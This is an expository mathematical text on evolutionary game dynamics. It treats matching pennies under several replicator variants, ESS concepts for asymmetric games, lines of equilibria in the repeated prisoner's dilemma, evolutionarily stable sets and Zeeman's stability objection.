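Mutation, separate generations and unequal waiting times can each destroy the closed orbits of rock-paper-scissors. Matching pennies is just as sensitive to the choice of dynamics and has only two variables. Two players each show Heads or Tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

Suppose that first players come from one large population and second players from another, so nobody meets a member of their own population. Let (1 + u)/2 be the share of Heads in the first population and (1 + v)/2 the share in the second. Both u and v lie between −1 and 1, and both are zero when each population mixes evenly. In the first population Heads earns v, Tails earns −v, and the average is uv. In the second, Heads earns −u, Tails earns u, and the average is −uv. Applying the replicator equation to each population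 separately gives

u' = (1 − u²)v, v' = −(1 − v²)u.

Even mixing is the only interior equilibrium. Its eigenvalues are ±i, so the linear test is inconclusive. The function

H = −½ ln(1 − u²) − ½ ln(1 − v²)

settles the matter. It has a strict minimum at the equilibrium and changes at the rate uv − uv = 0, so the orbits are closed curves. If the first population starts with 75% Heads and the second with 50%, the share of Heads in each swings between 25% and 75% for ever. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable.

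### Dividing by the mean payoff

John Maynard Smith used a different equation for two populations, in which each population's growth rates are divided by its mean payoff. Payoffs must then be positive, so let every player also receive a base payoff k above 1. The equations become

u' = (1 − u²)v/(k + uv), v' = −(1 − v²)u/(k − uv).

Near the equilibrium both denominators are close to k. The linearisation is therefore the old one slowed down by a factor of k, with eigenvalues ±i/k. But H now changes at the rate

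H' = −2u²v²/(k² − u²v²),

which is negative unless u or v is zero. An orbit cannot stay where only one of them is zero: if u = 0 and v ≠ 0, for instance, then u' = v/k. By LaSalle's principle the equilibrium is asymptotically stable. Since H grows without limit towards the boundary, every interior population converges to even mixing.

Near the equilibrium H is about r²/2, where r = √(u² + v²), and u²v² averages r⁴/8 over a rotation. Hence

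r' = −r³/(4k²).

With k = 2, a deviation of 0.1 takes about 2,400 time units, or 190 rotations, to halve.

Dividing by the mean payoff slows the winning population and speeds up the losing one. This causes damping because the winning population always moves away from even mixing and the losing population moves towards it. When uv is positive, the first population is winning, and u moves away from zero while v moves towards it. When uv is negative, the roles are reversed.

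With a single population, this adjustment would change only the speed along each orbit, because all growth rates would share one divisor. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, keeps its closed orbits. With two populations the divisors differ, so the adjustment changes the orbits themselves.

One can replace the division by any positive speed factor m that depends on a population's own mean payoff. Then

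H' = uv[m(uv) − m(−uv)].

The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if m falls as the mean payoff rises, and unstable if m rises with it. For example, multiplying growth by the mean payoff instead of dividing by it gives H' = 2u²v² and r' = r³/4, so orbits spiral out, although the linearisation again differs from the original only in speed. Hofbauer (1996) likewise notes in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* that some multipliers make almost all orbits converge to the boundary.

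The right factor depends on how strategies spread. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a model of imitation in which a player observes several others before changing strategy. Observing two or more is enough to stabilise the equilibrium of a cyclic game like this one, and the dynamics approach Maynard Smith's equation as the number of players observed grows.

### Separate generations

Now let each generation replace the last, with numbers of offspring proportional to payoffs. A strategy's share is multiplied by its payoff and divided by the mean, which gives

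u_new = (ku + v)/(k + uv), v_new = (kv − u)/(k − uv).

For such a map, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle, and unstable if any lies outside. Here the eigenvalues are 1 ± i/k, whose absolute value √(1 + 1/k²) exceeds 1, so the linear test shows that the even-mixing equilibrium is unstable. With k = 2, deviations grow by about 12% per generation, and a deviation of 0.01 reaches 0.1 in about 21 generations.

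Hofbauer and Sigmund state that this equilibrium repels globally. The product (1 − u²)(1 − v²) confirms it. In every generation the product changes by the factor

(k² − u²)(k² − v²)/(k² − u²v²)²,

which is below 1 at every interior state except the equilibrium. All other interior populations therefore move out to the boundary.

The change u_new − u is exactly (1 − u²)v/(k + uv), the right-hand side of the adjusted equation. Each generation is therefore one Euler step of length 1 for an equation whose equilibrium is asymptotically stable. The step overshoots, as in simulations of the hypercycle, and the cubic damping is too weak to offset the overshoot.

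With shorter steps, damping can offset overshooting. If only a fraction δ of each population is replaced at a time, overshooting makes small deviations grow at a rate of about δ/(2k²) per unit of time, while damping shrinks deviations of size r at a rate of r²/(4k²). The two rates balance at a radius of about √(2δ), which gives an attracting cycle. With δ = 0.01, each population's share of Heads swings between about 43% and 57%. This cycle really occurs in a population that renews itself in small batches.

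Hofbauer proposed another discrete model, in which the populations take turns. The second responds to u_new instead of u:

v_new = (kv − u_new)/(k − u_new v).

Both eigenvalues now lie on the unit circle, so the test is inconclusive once more. Hofbauer's simulations of a similar game suggested that orbits lie on smooth closed curves. For matching pennies one can prove it, because the quantity

(1 − u²)(1 − v²)/(k + uv)

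stays exactly the same from one round to the next and has a strict maximum at the equilibrium. With k = 2, the state (0.5, 0) moves to (0.5, −0.25), and the quantity is 0.375 at both.

| Dynamics | Eigenvalues at even mixing | Nearby populations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard replicator equation | ±i | circle on closed orbits |
| Growth divided by mean payoff | ±i/k | spiral in |
| Growth multiplied by mean payoff | ±ik | spiral out |
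| Separate generations, moving together | 1 ± i/k | spiral out |
| Separate generations, taking turns | on the unit circle | stay on closed curves |

### Why the standard equation cannot settle down

The closed orbits of the standard equation reflect a theorem about all two-population matrix games. Dividing both of its right-hand sides by (1 − u²)(1 − v²) changes only the speed along orbits and gives

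u' = v/(1 − v²), v' = −u/(1 − u²).

The rate of change of u no longer depends on u, nor that of v on v. By Liouville's theorem, such a flow preserves area, so a patch of states may change shape as it moves, but its area stays the same. A small patch around an asymptotically stable equilibrium would have to shrink to a point, so no interior equilibrium can be asymptotically stable.

The same argument works for any number of strategies. In the standard equation, ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) changes at a rate equal to the payoff difference between strategies i and j. This difference depends only on the other population's state, so the motion preserves volume in these logarithmic coordinates. Hofbauer credits this result to Ethan Akin, and it appears in Eshel and Akin (1983), *Coevolutionary Instability of Mixed Nash Solutions*. The theorem does not apply to the adjusted equation, because there each population's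 motion also depends on its own state through its mean payoff. In the same coordinates, the adjusted version of matching pennies shrinks area everywhere except at the equilibrium.

The theorem also applies to any face of the boundary on which some population still mixes, because that face is the state space of a smaller two-population game. An equilibrium in the face's interior cannot be asymptotically stable, so only corners can be. If an unused strategy earns as much as the one in use at a corner, the whole edge towards it consists of equilibria, because a population's payoffs do not depend on its own shares. Such a corner is not asymptotically stable. An equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable exactly when it is strict, meaning that each population uses a single strategy that earns strictly more than any alternative.

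Hofbauer also shows that the eigenvalues at an interior equilibrium come in pairs λ and −λ. The linear test can therefore never prove stability here, because either some eigenvalue has a positive real part, which makes the equilibrium unstable, or all of them have zero real part.

With three strategies in each population there can be two imaginary pairs, and closed orbits are no longer the rule. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the squared amplitudes of the two rotations. If the two frequencies are not in a simple ratio, averaging gives

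ρ₁' = ρ₁(aρ₁ − 2bρ₂), ρ₂' = ρ₂(bρ₂ − 2aρ₁),

with a and b determined by the payoffs. The factors of 2 follow from volume preservation, and they prevent stability whenever a and b are non-zero. If either number is positive, the corresponding rotation grows on its own. If both are negative, each dies out alone, but when aρ₁ = bρ₂ they grow together, much like the two tied rivals that could displace a resident strategy only as a pair. Growth is slow, taking a time proportional to 1/r² from a small deviation r, so Hofbauer warns that simulations need patience to show it.

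In zero-sum games, a and b are zero, and a conserved quantity keeps the equilibrium Lyapunov stable. The same holds if one population's payoffs are rescaled. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjectured that no other games have an isolated, stable interior equilibrium.

### What an ESS could mean for two populations

The theorem that every ESS is asymptotically stable applies to a single population, where newcomers meet one another. A mixed ESS survives because newcomers who do as well as residents against the residents do worse than residents against other newcomers. In matching pennies, a newcomer who always plays Heads earns the same as the evenly mixing residents and never meets another of its kind, so selection does not act against it. Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that such games have no mixed ESS.

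Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, sort later definitions by whether the residents must do better than newcomers in both populations, in total, or in at least one. In matching pennies, residents who mix evenly earn 0 against newcomers who deviate from even mixing by u in the first population and v in the second. Against each other, the newcomers earn uv in the first and −uv in the second.

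| Residents must do better | Condition | Does even mixing satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| in both populations | 0 > uv and 0 > −uv | never |
| in total | 0 > uv − uv | never |
| in at least one population | 0 > uv or 0 > −uv | if u and v are both non-zero |

Even the weakest condition fails if newcomers enter only one population, because newcomers and residents then earn the same payoff. Dubey and colleagues point out that authors disagree about whether to count such cases. If we count them, only strict equilibria qualify as ESSs. If we don't, the 50:50 mix is also an ESS. That mix is a centre under the standard replicator equation, asymptotically stable under the adjusted one, and repelling when generations are separate, so no condition on payoffs alone could predict all three outcomes.

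A pure ESS can fail as well. Dubey and colleagues consider a game in which the first strategy of each population ties with the second at the corner and beats it once the other population is mixed. If x and y are the shares of the first strategies, then with equal payoff advantages of 1

x' = x(1 − x)(1 − y), y' = y(1 − y)(1 − x).

The corner x = y = 1 satisfies the condition for newcomers in both populations. But the ratio y/x never changes, so populations that start at (0.9, 0.8) end at about (1, 0.89). Populations that start close to the corner stay close, but only those that start with x = y can reach it.

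Even the weakest condition expresses the idea that no joint deviation benefits both sides. Hofbauer and Sigmund call an equilibrium of this kind a Nash–Pareto pair. In the interior, these pairs are exactly the equilibria of rescaled zero-sum games. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, extend the connection to any number of players. They first remove the parts of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. Under mild assumptions, some joint change then makes everyone strictly better off at every mixed equilibrium that fails a certain second-order condition on the payoffs. Near each of these equilibria, there are also learning rules that no choice of step size can stabilise.

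The positive result of So and Ma concerns players who move gradually towards a noisy best response. In matching pennies, suppose a fraction η of each population revises at every step, choosing Heads with odds e^(2v/ε) in the first population and e^(−2u/ε) in the second, where ε measures the noise. The eigenvalues are 1 − η ± iη/ε, which lie inside the unit circle when η is below 2ε²/(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.02. Less noise requires smaller steps, but for any ε > 0 the equilibrium is stable if the steps are small enough. They prove the same for mixed equilibria that meet the second-order condition throughout a neighbourhood.

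Interaction within populations removes the difficulty. Sandholm remarks that payoffs independent of one's own population are natural under random matching but exceptional elsewhere. For instance, drivers from the same population delay each other when they share a route. Suppose crowding in matching pennies lowers the payoff to Heads by du in the first population and by dv in the second, and raises the payoff to Tails by the same amounts. The eigenvalues become −d ± i. The newcomers' total payoff is −d(u² + v²), so even mixing satisfies the "in total" condition for any positive d and is asymptotically stable under the standard equation.

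### Both roles in one population

The same animal may be an owner today and an intruder tomorrow. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, put both roles into one population, where each member has a rule for each role. Matching pennies then has four types. Heads–Heads beats Tails–Heads, which beats Tails–Tails, which beats Heads–Tails, which beats Heads–Heads, and opposite types tie. This is the four-strategy ring with a line of equilibria and two conserved products, so every interior orbit off that line is closed.

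The closed orbits depend on the game being zero-sum. In Richard Dawkins's battle of the sexes, females are coy or fast and males are faithful or philandering. Here, offspring are worth 15 to each parent, the cost of raising them is 20, and the cost of a long courtship to each partner is 3.

| Payoff to female, male | Faithful male | Philanderer |
|---|---|---|
| Coy female | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Fast female | 5, 5 | −5, 15 |

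If males and females form separate populations, the orbits circle a mixture of 5/6 coy females and 5/8 faithful males. In a single population, the outcome depends on how the rules for the two roles are combined. Let D be the product of the shares of the coy–philandering and fast–faithful types minus the product of the shares of the other two types. D is zero when the rules are combined at random, and its sign never changes.

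At an interior equilibrium of a one-population matrix game, the relevant eigenvalues add up to the average payoff against one's own type minus the overall average. Here this is proportional to (0 + 10 − 4 − 10)D = −4D. Populations spiral in to the line of equilibria when D is positive, spiral out towards the boundary when D is negative, and follow closed orbits when D = 0. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues add that genetic recombination, which breaks up combinations of rules, draws every interior population towards the surface D = 0.

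### Which results carry over

Strict equilibria are stable under the widest range of dynamics. In *Local Stability of Strict Equilibria under Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Sandholm (2012) shows that a strict equilibrium is Lyapunov stable as long as, near it, the correlation between strategies' rates of change and their payoffs stays above some positive number whenever the population is moving. It is also asymptotically stable if no other rest point lies nearby. With several populations, the correlation condition must hold in each.

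This condition even allows the equilibrium strategy to decline temporarily. Suppose three strategies earn 1, 0.9 and 0 at the corner where everyone uses the first. If their shares change at rates of −0.01, 0.04 and −0.03, these rates have a correlation of about 0.65 with the payoffs, although the first strategy is declining. Sandholm's Lyapunov function weights the share of each other strategy by how much less it earns than the first at the corner. Here the function is L = 0.1x₂ + x₃, which still falls at a rate of 0.026. The first strategy can decline only while some players still use the third. If the second strategy tied with the first, its weight would be zero, and L would no longer have a strict minimum at the corner.

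For mixed equilibria, the main results concern imitative dynamics, in which absent strategies stay absent and a strategy that earns more has a higher growth rate. Cressman (1997), in *Local stability of smooth selection dynamics for normal form games*, showed that at an interior equilibrium the Jacobian of any smooth dynamic of this kind is a multiple c ≥ 0 of the replicator equation's. This is because two strategies' growth rates are equal exactly where their payoffs are equal, so to first order the differences in growth are c times the differences in payoff. If c is positive, a regular ESS passes the linear stability test under all these dynamics, but imaginary eigenvalues also stay imaginary. Hofbauer found that the same is true for two populations, which is why changing the speed factor in matching pennies left the eigenvalues on the imaginary axis.

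The condition c > 0 fails, for example, when growth in the Hawk-Dove game depends on the cube of the payoff difference. The Hawk share x then obeys x' = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)³. The strategy with the higher payoff still grows faster, but c and the eigenvalue at the half-and-half mixture are both zero. The four-player game with a triple root has the same equation, so the mixture is still asymptotically stable, but the population returns to it slowly.

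Dynamics without imitation need a different proof. In the families Sandholm studied in 2010, people can switch to a strategy that nobody uses. Depending on the family, they compare their payoff with that of one alternative, compare an alternative with the population average, or choose a best response. Many of these rules are not differentiable, so the Jacobian may not exist. Each of Sandholm's Lyapunov functions is the sum of a measure of how much people could gain by switching and a large multiple of the share of people using strategies absent at the ESS. At a regular ESS, these strategies earn strictly less than those in use, so their share falls fast enough to offset any temporary rise in the first term. If one of them ties with the strategies in use, that offset is no longer guaranteed.

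At the all-Hawk corner with mild injuries, Doves earn the same as Hawks, so the margin is zero. When the Dove share is y, Hawks earn y more than Doves. The corner is still asymptotically stable under the standard example of each family of dynamics, but the order of the leading term differs between them.

| Rule for changing strategy | Equation for the Dove share y | Time to fall from 10% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
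| Replicator equation | y' = −y²(1 − y) | 92 |
| Compare with one alternative | y' = −y² | 90 |
| Compare with the average | y' = −y³ | 4,950 |
| Choose a best response | y' = −y | 2.3 |

With two strategies, every ESS is stable under all these rules. Sandholm left open whether this also holds for an ESS with ties when there are more than two strategies.

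## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: lines of equilibria

Most of the ties so far came from payoffs that happen to balance. In the Hawk-Dove game, M ties with the residents only because its payoffs against them average exactly 1/2. In a repeated game, two strategies can also tie because players using them behave alike. If nobody defects first, a player who always cooperates and a player who would punish a defection make the same moves and earn the same payoff. Every mixture of the two strategies is then an equilibrium, so these equilibria form a line, and each has a zero eigenvalue.

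The converse also holds in matrix games. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, an interior equilibrium with a zero eigenvalue always lies on a line of equilibria. Some of these are arbitrarily close to it, and a population that starts at one of them stays there. An equilibrium on such a line therefore cannot be asymptotically stable, although it may be Lyapunov stable.

The same is true in the interior of a face if the zero eigenvalue belongs to a deviation within the face, but it need not be true for a transversal eigenvalue. For example, the all-Hawk corner with mild injuries has a zero transversal eigenvalue but is isolated.

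### Ten rounds with three strategies

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma used here, a player either cooperates, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises their partner's by 3, or defects, which changes neither payoff. Suppose partners play ten rounds and the population contains three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

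| Payoff to | against always cooperate | against tit-for-tat | against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always defect | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat loses 1 to a defector in the first round and nothing afterwards. Let x be the share of tit-for-tat and d the share of defectors. The replicator equation becomes

x' = xd(18x − 1),

d' = d[10 − 27x − (10 − 18x)d].

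Without defectors, both right-hand sides are zero, so the whole edge between the two cooperative strategies consists of equilibria. At each equilibrium, the eigenvalue along the edge is zero. The other eigenvalue is the growth rate of rare defectors, who earn 30 − 27x while everyone else earns 20. It is therefore 10 − 27x, which changes sign at x = 10/27, about 37%.

| Tit-for-tat share on the line | Growth rate of rare defectors | After a few defectors appear |
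|---|---|---|
| below 1/18 | above 8.5 | defectors take over |
| between 1/18 and 10/27 | positive | defectors spread, then die out |
| 10/27 | 0 | the population stays nearby |
| above 10/27 | negative | defectors die out at once |

In the second row, the equilibrium is unstable even though cooperation survives. If 20% of the population play tit-for-tat and nearly everyone else always cooperates, a few defectors grow to about 30% of the population by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. As the unconditional cooperators become rarer, tit-for-tat gains and the defectors then die out, leaving about 69% tit-for-tat and 31% unconditional cooperators.

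Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study the same three strategies with infinitely many rounds. Their payoffs per round are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for that defector's victim. Along the cooperative edge, defectors grow at the rate 2 − 4x, so the line attracts where the tit-for-tat share x exceeds one half. Because the first round no longer counts, tit-for-tat earns as much against defectors as they earn against each other. The eigenvalues at the all-defector corner are 0 and −1, but x' is about 2x² along the edge towards tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat invades. With ten rounds, it earns 1 less in total against a defector than another defector would, and cannot invade when rare.

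### The attracting part and the Lyapunov–Malkin theorem

Above x = 10/27 the eigenvalues are zero and negative. The line is a centre manifold on which nothing moves, so by the reduction theorem each of these equilibria is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. A theorem named after Aleksandr Lyapunov and Ioel Malkin covers this kind of case directly. It applies to systems of the form

z' = Bz + Z(z, y), y' = Y(z, y),

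where all eigenvalues of B have negative real part, and the nonlinear terms Z and Y are zero whenever z = 0. The origin is then Lyapunov stable, and every solution that starts close enough to it converges to some state with z = 0. That state need not be the origin.

Here z is the defectors' share d. At x = 1/2, for example, the linearised equations are d' = −3.5d and u' = 4d, where u = x − 1/2. The theorem applies only if the second equation has no linear term. Replacing u with y = u + 8d/7 removes this term, because 4d − (8/7)(3.5d) = 0. The remaining terms all contain the factor d, so they vanish on the line as required.

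We can also use the new variable to predict where the population ends up. It barely changes while the defectors disappear, so a share d of defectors shifts the final share of tit-for-tat by about 8d/7. Starting from 50% tit-for-tat, 49% unconditional cooperators and 1% defectors, the population settles at about 51.1% tit-for-tat and does not return to 50%, because there is no selection along the line.

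### Two zero eigenvalues at the end of the attracting part

At x = 10/27 both eigenvalues are zero. With u = x − 10/27, the leading terms are

u' = 2.1d and d' = −27ud.

Linearisation keeps the first expression and drops the second. With 0.1% defectors, the linearised system predicts that their share stays constant while tit-for-tat gains 0.21 percentage points per unit of time indefinitely. Under the full equations, tit-for-tat gains only about 1.3 percentage points in total, because its growth makes the defectors die out.

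Dividing the second equation by the first gives the shape of the orbits:

d = 6.4(e² − u²),

where e is a small positive number. Each orbit is an arch that leaves the line near u = −e and returns to it near u = +e. For e = 0.01, the share of tit-for-tat rises from 36.0% to 38.1%, while defectors never exceed 0.064% of the population. Most of this movement takes about 22 time units.

Since the approximation omits smaller terms, the arches alone do not quite prove stability. An exact conserved quantity does. Let c = 1 − x − d be the share of unconditional cooperators. They earn 9d less than tit-for-tat, so ln(c/x) falls at the rate 9d, while ln(18 − 1/x) rises at the rate d if x exceeds 1/18. The quantity

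(c/x)(18 − 1/x)⁹

therefore never changes. At any given x it is largest without defectors, and along the line it has its only maximum at x = 10/27. That equilibrium is a strict maximum, so it is Lyapunov stable, for the same reason as the equilibria surrounded by closed orbits in rock-paper-scissors.

Like the stability of the all-Hawk corner, this result depends on shares not being negative. If d could be slightly negative, both u and d would move away from zero under the two leading equations.

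### Neutral stability

A neutrally stable strategy satisfies a weaker version of the ESS conditions. For every alternative q, the strategy p must satisfy

- q·Ap ≤ p·Ap, and
- if these payoffs are equal, q·Aq ≤ p·Aq.

The second inequality is strict for an ESS but may be an equality here. Bomze and Weibull (1995), in *Does Neutral Stability Imply Lyapunov Stability?*, state that in pairwise games neutral stability implies Lyapunov stability under the replicator equation. The Lyapunov function is the same product of shares used for an ESS. Near a neutrally stable p this product never falls but may stay constant.

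An equilibrium that uses every strategy is neutrally stable if and only if the matrix B of Chen and colleagues is positive semi-definite. The equal mixture in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors is an example, with B = 0.

When interactions are not pairwise, even an ESS can fail to be Lyapunov stable, as an example by Bomze and Weibull shows. For such games they propose two stronger conditions, strong uninvadability for asymptotic stability and strong unbeatability for Lyapunov stability.

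In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every equilibrium on the line with x above 10/27 is neutrally stable. Defectors earn less than the residents, and the alternatives that earn the same as the residents are mixtures of the two cooperative strategies, which earn 20 against one another.

The equilibrium at x = 10/27 is not neutrally stable, although it is Lyapunov stable. Defectors tie with the residents there, so the second condition applies. Against one another defectors earn 0, while the residents earn (17/27)(−10) + (10/27)(−1) = −20/3 against them. More generally, for a population near this equilibrium,

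p·Ax − x·Ax = 18ud,

which is negative whenever defectors are present and tit-for-tat is below 10/27.

As with the successful groups in the Hawk-Dove game, the difference lies in whether the residents' composition can change. In a population of pure strategists, defectors hurt unconditional cooperators more than tit-for-tat players, and the rising share of tit-for-tat stops the invasion. Suppose instead that each resident plays always cooperate with probability 17/27 and tit-for-tat with probability 10/27, and passes on these probabilities. The defectors' share then obeys

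d' = (20/3)d²(1 − d).

They grow from 1% to 2% in about 7.6 time units and eventually take over.

### Evolutionarily stable sets

When no single state on a line can be asymptotically stable, the line as a whole still may be. Thomas introduced a concept for this purpose in *On evolutionarily stable sets* (1985). In the form given by Weibull (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a non-empty closed set X of strategies is an evolutionarily stable set, or ES set, if every p in X has a neighbourhood in which

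p·Ay ≥ y·Ay for all y, with strict inequality when y is outside X.

Every member of an ES set is neutrally stable, and a single strategy forms an ES set exactly when it is an ESS. Weibull also lists the result that an ES set is asymptotically stable as a set under the replicator equation, so populations that start close enough to the set stay close and converge to it. The state they approach within the set depends on where they start.

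Replacing always cooperate with grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for ever, gives an example. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat earn 20 against each other and −1 against a defector, who earns 3 from either. All mixtures of the two are equilibria, and rare defectors decline at rate 17 everywhere on this line. For any p on the line and any population y with a share d of defectors, the advantage p·Ay − y·Ay is d(17 − 18d), which is positive when 0 < d < 17/18. The whole edge is therefore an ES set. The ratio of grim trigger to tit-for-tat stays at its initial value.

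No part of the line between always cooperate and tit-for-tat is an ES set. A closed segment that starts at a point above 10/27 has equilibria just outside it that earn the same payoff as its endpoint, so the strict inequality required for an ES set fails there. Extending the segment down to 10/27 adds a state that is not neutrally stable. Populations on the line therefore resist defectors as long as tit-for-tat remains common, but nothing keeps it common.

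The Hawk-Dove game with a line of equilibria, where M earns −1 against itself, has no such weak end. If w is again the Hawk excess and y is M's share, the half-and-half mixture's advantage is 2(w − y)², which is zero only on the line. The other equilibria have the same property, so the whole line is an ES set.

ES sets are also useful when individuals mix strategies, because many different populations then produce the same average behaviour. *Evolutionarily stable sets in mixed-strategist models* (Thomas, 1985) applied them to this case, in which a population usually settles at one of many possible states. *Evolutionarily Stable Sets* (Schlag, 2001) later gave an equivalent definition, based on simple fitness comparisons, for analytic fitness functions.

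Repeated games contain many more ties of this kind. *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games* (Ramazi and Cao, 2019) adds suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. It never cooperates with a defector or with another player of its own type, so it ties with always defect just as tit-for-tat ties with always cooperate.

In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, every player earns 0 in a population on the edge between always defect and suspicious tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat earns −1 against always defect but 10 against suspicious tit-for-tat, because the two take turns cooperating. It can therefore invade once suspicious tit-for-tat exceeds 1/11 of the population. Always defect is an ESS in the three-strategy game, but adding suspicious tit-for-tat makes it only neutrally stable. Ramazi and Cao report earlier results that, with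 a wide range of strategies, no pure strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is an ESS or can form an ES set.

### When a zero eigenvalue can be ignored

Along most of the cooperative line, the sign of the non-zero eigenvalue determines whether nearby populations return to the line, because the line is normally hyperbolic there. A curve of equilibria is normally hyperbolic at a point if the only eigenvalue with zero real part belongs to the direction of the curve. Nearby populations then approach or leave the curve exponentially, while populations on the curve do not move. In the ten-round game, normal hyperbolicity fails only at x = 10/27.

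The condition requires a curve of equilibria, not just a single zero eigenvalue. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Kohli and Haslam, 2016) overlooks this. It calls one equilibrium normally hyperbolic because it has a single zero eigenvalue, and classifies it by its other two eigenvalues. The same reasoning would wrongly classify the half-and-half mixture in the first Hawk-Dove game with M as stable, because its eigenvalues are 0 and −1/2. That mixture is an isolated equilibrium, and M invades it.

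Kohli and Haslam's own game contains the required curve. Two animals contest a territory that one of them owns, and each has one rule as owner and one as intruder. The four strategies are HH, HD, DH and DD, where H is Hawk, D is Dove and the first letter gives the owner's rule. For a territory worth 2 and an injury cost of 4, the average payoffs over the two roles are as follows.

| Payoff to | against HH | against HD | against DH | against DD |
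|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| HD | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| DH | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| DD | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

All four strategies earn 1/2 if half the owners and half the intruders play Hawk. This happens whenever HH and DD each have a share s and HD and DH each have a share 1/2 − s, so there is a line of equilibria from s = 0 to s = 1/2. The eigenvalues are 0, −s and 1/2 − s. When 0 < s < 1/2, only the first is zero and the third is positive, so these equilibria are unstable.

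For any other positive value of the territory below the cost of injury, every equilibrium with exactly one zero eigenvalue also lies on such a line. Kohli and Haslam's method therefore works for these values, but the reason they give is insufficient because one has to find the line first.

The end at s = 1/2, where half the population play HH and half DD, needs a separate calculation. Its eigenvalues are −1/2 and two zeros, but only one of the zeros belongs to the line. If a few HD players appear, their share y obeys

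y' = y²(1 − y)/2,

so they invade, taking about 101 time units to grow from 1% to 2%. They eventually replace everyone else, and owners then keep their territories without a fight.

### A line of equilibria outside matrix games

Strategies that behave alike can also produce curves of equilibria when payoffs are nonlinear. In *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) model a repeated game whose payoffs depend on a shared resource. Everyone in the population uses the same strategy, cooperating with probability p after the partner cooperated and with probability q after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0. The population's p and q change gradually as mutants with slightly different values take over.

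If n is the state of the resource, from 0 for depleted to 1 for full, the equations are

p' = qKF, q' = (1 − p)KF, n' = n(1 − n)(p + q − 1).

K is positive, and the sign of F shows whether selection favours more or less cooperation. The same F appears twice because a mutant's payoff depends only on how often it cooperates with the residents. Two mutants that cooperate equally often earn the same, even if they respond differently to cooperation and defection.

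An equilibrium inside the state space therefore must satisfy only two conditions, F = 0 and p + q = 1. Two conditions on three variables generally define a curve. More curves of equilibria lie at n = 0 and n = 1.

Mandal and colleagues find that one eigenvalue is always zero along the interior curve. A conserved quantity explains why. The first two equations leave

(1 − p)² + q²

constant, so the strategy's distance from tit-for-tat never changes. A disturbance that changes this distance is permanent, and no single equilibrium on the curve can be asymptotically stable.

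The other two eigenvalues determine whether populations return to the curve, and their real parts can change sign along it. In one version of the model, an institution rewards cooperators who meet defectors and punishes defectors who meet cooperators. Suppose cooperation costs 1 and gives the partner a benefit of 2 when the resource is depleted and 3 when it is full. Suppose also that the reward is 0.9 and the punishment is 0.3 when the resource is depleted, and that there is no reward and the punishment is 0.2 when it is full.

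With these numbers, an equilibrium attracts in the transverse directions if the average reward, weighted by 1 − n for the depleted state and n for the full state, exceeds the average punishment. The curve is therefore transversely stable for n below 0.75 and unstable above it. At n = 0.75, where p is about 0.65 and q about 0.35, the other two eigenvalues are purely imaginary.

Mandal and colleagues report that stable oscillations arise through Hopf bifurcations on this curve. Because the distance from tit-for-tat is conserved, such a cycle can attract only populations at the same distance. The cycles at nearby distances are slightly different, so a disturbance usually moves the population from one cycle to another.

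### Zeeman's objection

Zeeman doubted that such models are suitable for applications. He called a game stable if every sufficiently small change in its payoff matrix leaves the pattern of orbits the same, and advised using stable games wherever such changes are meaningful. He proved that a stable game has at most one equilibrium in the interior of each face, so no stable game has a line of equilibria. The proof uses matrices in which every determinant formed from a set of rows and the matching columns is non-zero. An arbitrarily small change can turn any matrix into one of these, and such a matrix allows at most one equilibrium in the interior of each face. The four payoffs for always cooperate and tit-for-tat are all 20, so their determinant is zero.

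His example was a game about animal conflict that John Maynard Smith and George Price had introduced. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, analyse a version with five strategies, one of which dies out in the case considered here. Of the other four, Hawks always escalate a fight and Mice always retreat from one. Bullies escalate against opponents who don't, but retreat if the opponent escalates. Retaliators escalate only in response. If the prize is worth 6, a serious injury costs 10 and a long contest wastes 2, the payoffs are these:

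| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Mouse | against Bully | against Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Mouse | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bully | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Retaliator | −2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Mice and Retaliators never escalate against each other, so every mixture of them is an equilibrium. With a share x of Retaliators, rare Hawks grow at the rate 4 − 8x and rare Bullies at 4 − 6x. Both rates are negative only when x exceeds two thirds, so the line of equilibria attracts only there. A population of Retaliators is therefore Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Schuster and colleagues point out that random fluctuations can let Mice accumulate until Hawks or Bullies invade, after which the population may return to Retaliators and repeat the cycle.

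Zeeman described the Retaliator as only a weak attractor. When he changed the game to make it stable, the Retaliator became a proper attractor, but a mixture of Hawks and Bullies unexpectedly became another.

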